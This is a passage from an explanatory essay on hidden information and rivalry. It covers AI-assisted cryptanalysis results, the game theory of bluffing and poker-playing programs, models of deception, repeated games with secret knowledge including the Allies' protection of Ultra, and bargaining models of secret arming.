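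Green considers the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013. He stresses that the HAWK attack applied known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics. This worries him about public-key schemes, because he thinks too few people have studied their hard problems to rule out further attacks. He is more relaxed about symmetric ciphers, whose designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Aumasson agrees and goes further, predicting that language models won't break any established scheme. He finds Mythos's failure to do better against AES more significant than its success.

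Another of Anthropic's results slightly weakens that prediction. LEA is a lightweight symmetric cipher with 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^86 work, which is infeasible. Anthropic says Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The analysis is unfinished, and 11 rounds of margin remain, but the improvement is much larger than any Mythos achieved against AES.

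### Flaws above the hard problem

A cipher can be broken even if the mathematical problem it relies on remains hard. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), a study with several co-authors from Anthropic, tested whether five AI models could break 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly unsuccessful entries in NIST competitions. Each model read the source code and wrote an attack program, which the researchers ran against fresh secrets to check that it worked.

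The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks, though they may have memorized some of those attacks in training. Of the other 142, nearly all of which had no published practical attack, 14 were broken at full strength by at least one model. Ten of the 14 had bugs in their reference code, two had gaps in their specifications, and only two, SpoC and KINDI, had flawed designs.

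SpoC skips one scrambling step if the message is empty. An attacker who makes two requests, one of them with an empty message, can learn enough of its internal state to work backwards to the full 128-bit key, and a longer key would not have prevented this. KINDI's designers left out a standard safeguard because they had an incorrect proof that it was unnecessary.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) found the same pattern using AI agents that proposed and tested attacks, which a human then reviewed. Eight published constructions failed, and in each the flaw was one level above the hard problem it relied on. One was a commitment scheme meant to lock its user into a single message, but the user could later claim to have committed to any message.

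So far the hard mathematical problems behind encryption have mostly held up, but reported attacks now exploit flaws in design as well as in code. In the benchmark, the hash function Blender and the encryption scheme LOCKER were broken only through coding errors. In November 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that an unreleased model had broken both designs. After fixing LOCKER's code, the model cut the memory needed for a calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. These are the company's own claims, and both designs are old candidates that NIST never adopted.

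AI has helped defenders too. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK that, if correct, would have made longer keys nearly useless. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes implementing the attack with AI models over two days. When he doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity tied to the number of attempts required grew about 360-fold, but the claimed attack allowed only roughly eightfold growth. One of the proposers, Cong Ling, accepted that an assumption had failed. TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic model traced the origin of five numbers behind US government elliptic curves, which some people had long suspected of concealing a back door, and found no weakness.

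Saarinen concludes that AI "can't find bugs that aren't there", so security improves as designers fix what it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same argument about software flaws, that heavy investment by both sides eventually favours the defender. The argument is strongest for schemes like HAWK that nobody has deployed yet. Replacing a cipher already built into hardware takes years, and an attacker with the better model could keep a discovery secret and exploit it during that time.

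### What a key cannot cover

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has long warned against expecting too much from ciphers. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), he contrasts cryptography, where mathematics greatly favours the defender, with computer security, where attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other. Cryptography has to run in software, on networks, with people operating it, and each of these adds weaknesses. He also wrote there that AI "isn't advancing cryptography", but eight weeks later, in late July, Schneier (2026) described new results as something to watch in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*. His contrast still holds, and most contests between rival agents are closer to computer security than to cryptography.

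Encryption protects content that passes between parties who share a key and want to understand each other. A state hiding its weakness in a negotiation has no such partner, because the rival it is talking to is also the one trying to detect the weakness. The state's behaviour also has to achieve something besides concealment. A one-time pad works because what the eavesdropper sees does not depend on the message. To get the same protection, an army would have to behave identically whether it was strong or weak, but strength that never affects what an army does is of little use to it.

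Encrypted messages can reveal information even when nobody can read them. Suppose a headquarters sends 100 encrypted messages on a normal day and 1,000 on the day before an attack. An eavesdropper could predict the attack from the count alone. To hide the pattern, the headquarters would have to send 1,000 messages every day, most of them dummies. The number of messages needed grows in proportion to the real peak, whereas lengthening a key makes a brute-force search exponentially harder. Hiding physical activity the same way would be more expensive, since dummy fuel convoys cost much more than dummy messages.

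The same division would apply to an AI agent in a negotiation. It could encrypt its plans and its messages to allies so well that no foreseeable computer could decrypt them. The opposing agent would still see every offer the first agent made or refused and how long it took to answer.

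## Game theory of bluffing and what a perfect opponent model cannot reveal

An agent that can't hide its offers and threats can still make them less informative by choosing some of them at random. Poker players do this when they bluff, and game theory can be used to calculate exactly how much a bluffer can hide from an opponent who knows its strategy.

### Bluffing in a game with one bet

Two players, a bettor and a caller, compete for a pot of P chips. The bettor is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which beats the caller's, or a weak hand, which loses to it, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, which ends the game and gives the pot to the better hand, or bet B chips. After a bet, the caller either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the B chips, and then the better hand takes everything.

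The bettor always bets a strong hand. Suppose that a share q of all its bets are bluffs with weak hands. Calling wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand, so on average it earns

q(P + B) − (1 − q)B

Folding earns zero. If calling earns more, the caller should always call, and the bettor should then stop bluffing. If calling earns less, the caller should always fold, and the bettor should then bluff with every weak hand. The frequencies are stable only when calling and folding earn the same, which happens at q = B/(P + 2B).

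The caller's frequency follows the same way. If the caller calls a share c of bets, a bluff earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero when c = P/(P + B). When P and B are both 100, one third of bets are bluffs and the caller calls half the time.

Suppose the caller now learns the bettor's exact strategy, perhaps by reading its source code. When it faces a bet, it knows how often the bettor bluffs but not whether this bet is a bluff. Calling wins 200 one time in three and loses 100 two times in three, which averages to zero, the same as folding. The caller therefore gains nothing by changing its play.

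The table shows what the bettor earns at other bluffing frequencies if the caller knows the frequency and responds as well as it can.

| Bluffs as a share of bets | Caller's best response | Bettor's average | Caller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fold | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | Fold | 67 | 33 |
| 33% | Either | 75 | 25 |
| 40% | Call | 67 | 33 |
| 50% (bets every hand) | Call | 50 | 50 |

If the cards were face up, each player would average 50 chips. Hiding the hand therefore earns the bettor an extra 25, but only if it bluffs at the right frequency. An opponent with a good model of the bettor wins back part of the 25 if the bettor bluffs slightly too much or too little, and all of it if the bettor always or never bluffs.

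Even when the bettor bluffs at the right frequency, its behaviour reveals a lot about its hand. A caller who guesses "strong" after a bet and "weak" after a check is right 75% of the time. That accuracy doesn't help the caller, because the bettor chose its bluffing frequency with such a caller in mind. Larger bets leave the caller less certain. When the bet is a tenth of the pot, 8% of bets are bluffs, compared with 48% when it is ten times the pot.

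### The minimax theorem and Kuhn poker

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. His minimax theorem states that each such game has a value v. One player has a strategy, often a mixed one, that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that holds that player's average to at most v.

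The guarantee holds even against opponents who know the strategy in advance. In the one-bet game, the value to the bettor is 75, so the bettor could publish its bluffing frequency and still average 75 against a superintelligent caller.

Harold Kuhn's three-card poker, from 1950, is the standard small example. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Either player may then bet one chip. In equilibrium, the first player bets a Jack with some probability between zero and one third, and bets a King three times as often, so a quarter of its opening bets are bluffs. The formula above gives the same quarter for a pot of 2 and a bet of 1. The first player loses on average 1/18 of a chip per hand, and however well it models the opponent, it cannot reduce that loss while the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy.

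### What game-playing programs have shown

Full-sized poker has far too many situations to solve by hand. Most of the successful programs use a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, records how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

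In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta used a faster version of the method to build Cepheus, which plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* reports that the computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. An opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy perfectly could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the forced opening bets) per hand. This is why *Heads-up limit poker is solved* (2017) describes the game as essentially solved. This result is the most direct evidence in this section because the researchers calculated what a perfect opponent model would earn instead of inferring it from matches.

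Nobody can do that calculation for the no-limit game, where players choose their bet sizes, so the evidence comes from play. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which computes a rough strategy for the whole game and refines it during each hand. Libratus beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

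The two researchers' next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The minimax theorem doesn't cover six-player poker. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose if several opponents change their play at once, so Pluribus's success is an empirical finding with no theoretical guarantee.

Stratego has much more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways, whereas a hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes a former world champion, Vincent de Boer, who expected DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship.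 In a 2023 demonstration there, DeepMind's program won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference partly to the opponents on Gravon, who were far from the top level and did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. They therefore had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

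Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, played the program Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to identify from how they moved. In a smaller variant that calls for more bluffing, it won all four of its 50-game series against top players.

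A side experiment by Sokota and colleagues suggests that Ataraxos's strength did not come mainly from reading its opponent. The program uses a trained belief model to guess the hidden pieces before it searches for a move. When they replaced that model's guesses with ones that would suit an opponent who moves at random, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 2148, and the margins of error overlapped. When they instead let the search depart freely from the strategy learned in training, the rating fell to 1733. The rest of the program may also have learned to infer hidden pieces, so replacing the belief model may not have removed all of its ability to read the opponent.

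The approach has since worked in a faster game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. None of these matches shows how much a perfect opponent model would win. Twenty games, or even 256, may be too few for a person to find a weakness that a stronger machine would exploit.

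General-purpose language models are much worse at hiding their cards. Provost and colleagues, who work for a company that sells poker training, had each model play 5,000 no-limit hands against the company's own program. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3, the best performer, lost 16. Before the first shared cards were dealt, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it held.

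The company's program did not exploit this, because it doesn't adapt to its opponents. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who notices the pattern. The scores therefore probably understate how much the language models would lose to a good modeller.

Part of the problem seems to be that the models have trouble applying knowledge they already have. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a library of advice written by expert players, including how often to raise or fold particular hands. GPT-5.5's losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

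### Being fooled and being uncertain

The caller in the one-bet game is uncertain but not deceived. When it sees a bet, it believes there is a one-third chance of a bluff, and over many hands one third of bets are bluffs. Its beliefs are also correct on average across all hands. On three quarters of hands it sees a bet and thinks the hand is weak with probability one third, and on the rest it sees a check and is sure the hand is weak. These probabilities average to one half, the true share of weak hands. The caller still folds to half of the bluffs, so it makes mistakes on particular hands even though its probabilities are correct.

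A fooled caller misjudges how often the bettor bluffs. If it believes that only a tenth of bets are bluffs, it always folds, and the bettor can win every pot by betting every hand. Better modelling would correct this error. Distinguishing being fooled from being uncertain makes the two views in this debate easier to reconcile, because more capable agents should be harder to fool but may remain just as uncertain.

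In 2003, the economist Vincent Crawford modelled when lies succeed, basing his model on the Allied choice between landing at Calais and Normandy. An attacker picks one of two sites, and a defender guards one. In the version in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, the attacker earns 2 at the better site or 1 at the worse site if the site is unguarded, and −1 if it is guarded. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. In equilibrium, the attacker picks the better site 40% of the time, the defender guards it 60% of the time, and the attacker earns 0.2 on average.

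Suppose the attacker first sends a message about where it will land, and lying carries no penalty. Crawford's *Deceived while Rational* (2019) explains why the message can't matter between fully rational players. If the message contained useful information, the defender would use it, leaving the attacker worse off than if the message had been uninformative. So the attacker sends an uninformative message and the defender ignores it.

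Lies succeed in the 2003 model because some players reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest imagined sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A level-1 player chooses the best response to them, a level-2 player does the same against level-1 players, and so on. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and respond to the whole mixture.

If sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as with no message. If they are rare, sophisticated attackers send whatever message misleads the most common type of defender, then attack the worse site and earn 1 instead of 0.2. A sophisticated defender facing one of them may also guard the wrong site, because it correctly expects most attackers to be limited reasoners and plays against those. Crawford's working paper *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001) notes that in many cases rational players exploit the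 others without being fooled themselves.

If advanced agents replace limited reasoners, lying should no longer benefit them, but they should still randomize their moves. High capability alone may not get them to equilibrium, however. Crawford points out that players can learn an equilibrium by repeating the same game often enough, but in a new situation they have to find it by reasoning. Two AI systems in an unprecedented crisis might each misjudge how many steps ahead the other is thinking, and one could still fool the other.

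### When a good model does help

The bettor's protection depends on keeping its source of randomness private. Computer programs usually pick "random" actions with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows both can predict the result. A caller who can do this knows whether the bettor would bluff with a weak hand. If the bettor wouldn't bluff, every bet comes from a strong hand and the caller folds. If it would, it bets every hand, so the caller calls and averages 50. The caller's overall average rises from 25 to 50, the same as it would earn with the cards face up. An AI agent is in a similar position to the bettor if its opponent holds a copy of it and can reproduce its random choices.

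The hidden fact must also leave no trace. Suppose the bettor has a nervous habit that lets the caller tell a bluff from a strong bet with 60% accuracy. A 60% detector was useless in the bargaining example at the start, but it helps here because the caller was exactly balanced between calling and folding, so any extra evidence can change its decision. The bettor has to cut its bluffs from a third of its bets to a quarter, and its average falls from 75 to 67. If the caller is 90% accurate, the bettor's average is 53, so hiding its hand gains it almost nothing. Cards on a server leave no trace for the other player to read, but armies and laboratories do, so the poker results probably exaggerate how well a state could hide by randomising.

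### When both sides would rather avoid a fight

The minimax theorem also requires the players' interests to be directly opposed, but rivals who both dislike war share at least one interest. Shared interests can make talk informative. Crawford summarises his 1982 work with Joel Sobel, in which a sender who knows something talks to a receiver who must act on it. The sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and it can convey more information the closer their interests are. If their interests are too far apart, the receiver learns nothing. The same is true of B's announcement in Fearon's model, even though both sides want peace.

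Suppose each call in the one-bet game also destroys 20 of each player's chips, to represent the damage of war. In equilibrium, bluffs rise from 33% to 40% of bets, and the caller calls 45% of bets. A caller who knows these frequencies is still indifferent between calling and folding, so the main result still holds. Fights are no rarer, since a call still occurs in about 38% of hands. Bargaining theorists have used the same kind of mixing to explain why states might randomise how heavily they arm.

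The players now waste about 15 chips per hand between them. The bettor averages 68 chips and the caller 17, so both would prefer to agree on a 75–25 split before seeing the cards. But once the bettor holds a strong hand, it would refuse the split because it expects 136 chips from playing on.

More uncertainty does not always mean more fighting. If a call destroys 60 chips on each side, the caller always folds and the bettor bets every hand. The caller then learns nothing about the bettor's hand from a bet, and the bettor takes the whole pot without a fight.

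Being readable can also be an advantage, which it never is in the zero-sum game. Suppose the cost is again 20, and the caller can commit in advance to calling just over 45% of bets, in a way the bettor can check. Bluffing is no longer profitable, so the bettor stops. Fights fall from 38% of hands to 23%, the caller's average rises from 17 to 23, and the bettor's average stays at 68. However, the caller must be unable to change its mind, because once the bettor stops bluffing, the caller would do better to fold to every bet.

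## Repeated games and the cost of using secret knowledge

A poker player gets new cards every hand, so revealing one hand does not affect the next. A government that can read its rival's messages may keep the same secret for years, and each time it acts on what it reads, the rival may work out from the action that its messages are being read. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes this as a trade-off between short-term gain and a long-term information advantage.

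The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed the trade-off in the 1960s. In their model, two players repeat the same zero-sum game many times. Before the first round, chance picks one of two states, a or b, each with its own table of payoffs. The state never changes. One player, called the informed player, learns the state, while the uninformed player knows only the probability p that the state is a. In each round the informed player chooses a row of the table and the uninformed player chooses a column. Both players see both choices, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs, which could give the state away. Each player wants the best long-run average payoff.

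If the informed player ignores what it knows and plays the same way in both states, the game is in effect the average of the two tables, weighted by p. Call its value u(p). Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the real game is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. A function is concave if its graph never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The long-run value at p is the height at p of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u.

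### Three games with different answers

Whether the informed player should use its secret depends on the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) shows this with three small games, each with two equally likely states.

In the first game, the informed player earns 1 for Top and Left in state a, 1 for Bottom and Right in state b, and 0 otherwise. If it ignores the state, u(p) = p(1 − p), so it earns 1/4 a round. If it uses the secret fully, by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, it averages 1/2 in the first round. But its opponent then knows the state and can choose the column that gives the informed player 0 in every later round. The two strategies have earned the same total after two rounds, and after that ignoring the secret is better. The graph of p(1 − p) is already concave, so the string lies flat against it and the secret adds nothing to the informed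 player's long-run average.

If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, so that the informed player loses 1 wherever it used to win 1, it does better to use its secret than to ignore it. If it ignores the state, it loses an average of 1/4 a round. If it uses the secret, it can always choose the row that contains only zeros and lose nothing. Its opponent can learn the state from this choice but can't use that knowledge to change the payoff.

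The third game has three columns:

| State and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player ignores the state, its opponent chooses Right, where the payoffs average zero. If it reveals the state, its opponent chooses Middle in state a or Left in state b, where the payoffs are zero.

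The best strategy reveals part of the secret. The informed player picks Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, otherwise picks Bottom, and then repeats that row forever. An opponent who sees Top thinks state a is 75% likely. The opponent would lose 3 a round on average by choosing Left and 1 by choosing Middle or Right, so the informed player earns 1 a round. With probability 1/4, the informed player has to act forever as if the opposite state were true.

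| Game | Ignoring the secret | Full use, first round | Full use, later rounds | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Signs reversed | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three columns | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the advantage runs out

The informed player can steer its opponent towards any set of beliefs that average to the prior. In the three-column game, u is 0 at a belief of 1/2 but 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, so the informed player splits 1/2 into those two beliefs. The height of the string at each p is the value of the best split.

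The informed player cannot do better than this for long, because doing so reduces its opponent's uncertainty. Renault proves that in each round the opponent's belief moves, on average, by exactly as much as the informed player's behaviour depends on the state. The squared changes in the opponent's probability of state a add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p) over all rounds, so the informed player can use its secret heavily in a few rounds or slightly in many.

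Over T rounds, its average can exceed the long-run value by at most

M · Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T

where M is the size of the largest payoff, pₖ is the prior probability of state k, and the sum covers all the states. With two equally likely states the sum is 1. In the first game the excess is therefore at most 0.1 a round over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. The total excess can grow no faster than √T, which is also how fast the hidden bits accumulated in the radio problem described earlier.

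The uninformed player can enforce this limit without working out the secret. For each possible state, it keeps a running average of what the informed player would have earned from the moves so far if that state were the true one. In the first game, it tries to keep both averages at or below 1/4. If the average for state a is too high, it plays Left less often. This requires a good memory and knowledge of the possible payoffs, but no model of the opponent. As in two-player poker, a better model would not help it against an informed player who plays perfectly.

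### Protecting Ultra

A hider that exploits a secret capability reveals it. A finder has the same problem when it acts on a secret inference. In the bargaining example, if A regularly offered 60 to strong opponents and 20 to weak ones, later opponents would realise that A had a working detector, and the weak ones would put more effort into disguise.

The Allies faced this problem in the Second World War with Ultra, their name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers. The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, barred attacks on specific land or sea targets that Ultra had revealed unless commanders also arranged reconnaissance or some other cover. "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source, because a suspicious enemy could change its ciphers and deprive the Allies of intelligence on every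 front. Officers could tell pilots only what the Allies might have learned by other means. Orders to units not cleared for Ultra could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation.

*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar review by the US intelligence board USCIB, describes five ways to disguise the source of information from intercepted communications. These include using reconnaissance as cover, passing on the information in prisoner interrogation reports or in reports from invented secret agents, and crediting it to a less valuable intercept.

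From July 1941 the British could read an Italian naval cipher and knew in advance of almost every convoy to North Africa. *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea* (Stille, 1994) describes how they sent an aircraft from Malta to "discover" a convoy before ships or bombers attacked it. The share of Axis cargo that failed to reach Libya rose from 16% between June and October to 62% in November.

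Mathematically, a cover flight changes what the opponent can observe. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) deals with games where the uninformed player sees only signals of the informed player's actions. In these games, actions reveal nothing if they produce the same signals in every state, and the theorem still holds once u is recalculated on that basis. A good cover source therefore lets the informed player use more of the secret without revealing it.

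A cover flight explains one sighting better than it explains a long run of them. Suppose unguided aircraft would find one convoy in five and guided aircraft would find four in five. If aircraft find eight of the next ten convoys, the odds that something is guiding them rise about 4,000-fold. To avoid this, the British would have had to let more convoys pass or fly many searches over empty sea. Yet they went on reading the cipher, with few interruptions, until Italy's armistice. A more capable opponent would probably have kept a tally and found the pattern, so cover stories that worked in 1941 may not work against advanced AI systems.

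Secrecy also hurt the Allies. In December 1941 Force K, the British cruiser and destroyer group at Malta, ran into an Italian minefield and ceased to be an effective force. Stille thinks the British might have avoided this if they had passed on what they had already learned from Ultra about Italian minelaying. According to Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine*, the Allies could not use the intelligence at all when nobody could supply a cover story in time.

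No cover story could hide the sinkings themselves. A lecture published by King's College London (1992) describes how the losses led Germany to send U-boats and more aircraft to the Mediterranean, which neutralised Malta and cancelled the value of the convoy decrypts. The Germans could react to the losses without knowing their cause, much as the uninformed player reacts to its running averages.

### The Coventry legend

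The most famous story about protecting Ultra is almost certainly false. In the story, Winston Churchill knew that German bombers would attack Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 and let the city burn to keep the source safe. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces it to three books, the first of which F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer, wrote entirely from memory and published in 1974. According to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, Winterbotham claimed that a decrypt naming the city arrived at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street.

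Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, found a different account in the documents. Decrypts had shown that a major raid called Moonlight Sonata was imminent, but not its target. An intelligence report of 12 November listed five possible targets, all in London or elsewhere in south-east England. A captured German airman had named Coventry and Birmingham, but British analysts doubted him because later information pointed to London. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill was leaving for the country when he read the latest intelligence. He turned back because he expected an attack on London, and spent the night waiting for it on the Air Ministry roof.

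The government did not hold back its defences either. An Air Staff note in the National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* records that orders went out at 3 a.m. on 14 November for a counter-plan that included jamming German radio beams, bombing the airfields and transmitters, and massing night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders. Gilbert writes that once the beams revealed the target, the RAF kept fighters over Coventry and sent bombers against German airfields. The raid still killed 507 civilians.

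Nobody can prove that Winterbotham's telephone call never happened, but Churchill's return to London makes little sense if he knew the bombers were going elsewhere. The convoy campaign is much better evidence of what the Allies gave up to protect Ultra.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes very patient players. In the first game, if the chance of another round is fixed and below one half, using the secret at once earns more than ignoring it. The uninformed side also needs a good record of the past. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of short-lived ones. The theorem still holds if each of them sees all past actions, but if they see those actions imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more.

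Secrets can also change over time. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) describes Renault's result that a game still has a long-run value, with a similar formula, when the state changes at random. If chance picks a new state every round, the informed player in the first game can earn 1/2 forever, because old information is useless to its opponent. Ultra combined both kinds of secret. Each convoy's route was new information that the British could use up, but they had to protect the lasting secret that they could read the cipher.

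If the game isn't zero-sum, revealing part of a secret can help both sides. In an example from Tomala's *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (2021), partial disclosure raises the informed party's payoff from 0 to 3 and the listener's from 5 to 6.

When both players have secrets, as most rivals do, an indefinitely long game may have no value. In an example that Renault takes from Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, one player can guarantee itself only −1/4 a round, while the other can guarantee only that the first gets no more than 0. Whichever player can predict the other's whole strategy can claim the difference. Better modelling therefore helps here, unlike against an equilibrium strategy in poker. If the number of rounds is fixed, however, the minimax theorem applies and the gap disappears.

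### When one use is enough

The only disadvantage of using a secret is that its owner loses the later benefits. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends part of the theorem to many other ways of valuing a long contest, but only ones in which no finite set of rounds affects the total. It therefore does not cover a surprise attack that settles the whole contest.

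In a single round of the first game, using the secret fully is best and earns 1/2, twice the long-run value. Renault also proves that the informed player's average payoff never rises as the number of rounds increases. A player who knows which round is last can ignore the secret until then. Suppose nine ordinary rounds are followed by a final one with stakes 20 times as large. Using the secret fully in the first round earns 0.5 in total, because the opponent knows the state from then on. Ignoring it throughout earns 7.25, and saving it for the last round earns 12.25.

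Until that last round, the informed player behaves exactly as it would without the secret, so a finder who watches only its moves learns nothing about it. The finder would have to look for other evidence, such as traces left by building or testing the capability.

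## Bargaining theory on why rivals create secrets and when they disclose them

In the bargaining and poker examples so far, one player randomly receives a secret, such as a strong army or a weak card. Real states choose how heavily to arm and how much to learn about their own forces, and these choices can create uncertainty where none existed. A state can also remove uncertainty by proving to a rival what the rival would otherwise have to guess.

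### Why states arm unpredictably

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that start with no private information. Each secretly invests in its military, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight. In a large class of such models, both states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

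The worked example from the opening section can show why. A and B dispute a stake worth 100, and war costs each side 10. A strong B expects 60 from war and a weak B expects 20. Now suppose B can choose to become strong by secretly spending 10 on arms.

If A is sure that B has not armed, it offers 20. B would then do better to arm, refuse the offer and fight, which earns it 60 − 10 = 50. If A is sure that B has armed, it offers 60. B will accept and never use its weapons, so it would do better to save their cost and keep the whole 60. B gains by departing from any level of arms that A confidently expects, so no predictable level can be an equilibrium.

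In equilibrium, B arms two thirds of the time, which makes A indifferent between offering 60 and offering 20. A offers 60 three quarters of the time, which makes B indifferent about arming. War breaks out when an armed B receives an offer of 20, which happens 17% of the time. A can know these frequencies without knowing whether B has armed this time.

Meirowitz and Ramsay's general result in *Investing in Failure* is that war is possible in equilibrium exactly when the states randomise their investments. They also warn against assuming fixed odds that a state is strong, such as fifty-fifty, because states that choose their own arms will rarely produce those odds. The opening example assumed fixed odds, but they become two in three when B chooses for itself.

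Suppose A now gets a detector for secret arms, and both sides know how accurate it is.

| Detector accuracy | How often B arms | Chance of war | A's average return | B's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 67% | 17% | 40 | 50 |
| 70% | 82% | 9% | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 95% | 3% | 40 | 50 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 40 | 50 |

Better detection makes war rarer but leaves neither side better off. An unarmed B becomes more likely to get the low offer, so B arms more often, and its extra spending on weapons exactly equals what the two sides save by fighting less. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) raises a similar worry that institutions that settle disputes may encourage states to militarise by making war less likely.

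This result depends on arms being cheap. If arming costs 30, a detector with 70% accuracy lowers the chance that B arms from 67% to 46% and the chance of war from 50% to 19%, and it raises A's average return.

The possibility of secret arming can also get a state attacked when it has no weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that peace prevails when rivals can see military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. If a state can invest undetected, it may be tempted to complete a weapon before its rival can respond, and the rival may strike first without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

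In the example, suppose A can attack before B finishes arming. A would then be fighting a weak B, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60. Waiting gives A 80 if B has no programme and 40 if B has one. A therefore attacks whenever it thinks a programme is more likely than not, even if B doesn't have one. If A could watch B closely, B would gain nothing by starting a programme, because the resulting war would give B 20, the same as peace without a programme. Better detection helps a lot here, as long as it can confirm that B has no programme as well as detect one.

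### When a state has to learn its own strength

States are often unsure how well their own forces would fight. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, note that Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a receiver whose strength neither of them knows. Before the offer, the receiver can spend resources to learn its strength, but the proposer sees neither whether it did so nor what it learned.

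If the receiver cannot learn more about its strength, the proposer offers exactly what the receiver expects from war on average, and the receiver accepts. But this offer gives the receiver the strongest possible reason to learn, because it leaves the receiver indifferent between accepting and fighting, and almost any news would change what it should do.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of the paper's parameter sets, with the stake scaled to 100. War costs each side 25 on average, and the receiver's payoff from war could be anything from 0 to 50.

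| Cost of learning | Chance that the receiver learns | Offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 42 | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 40 | 19% |
| 2.25 | 83% | 35 | 25% |
| 4 | 74% | 30 | 30% |
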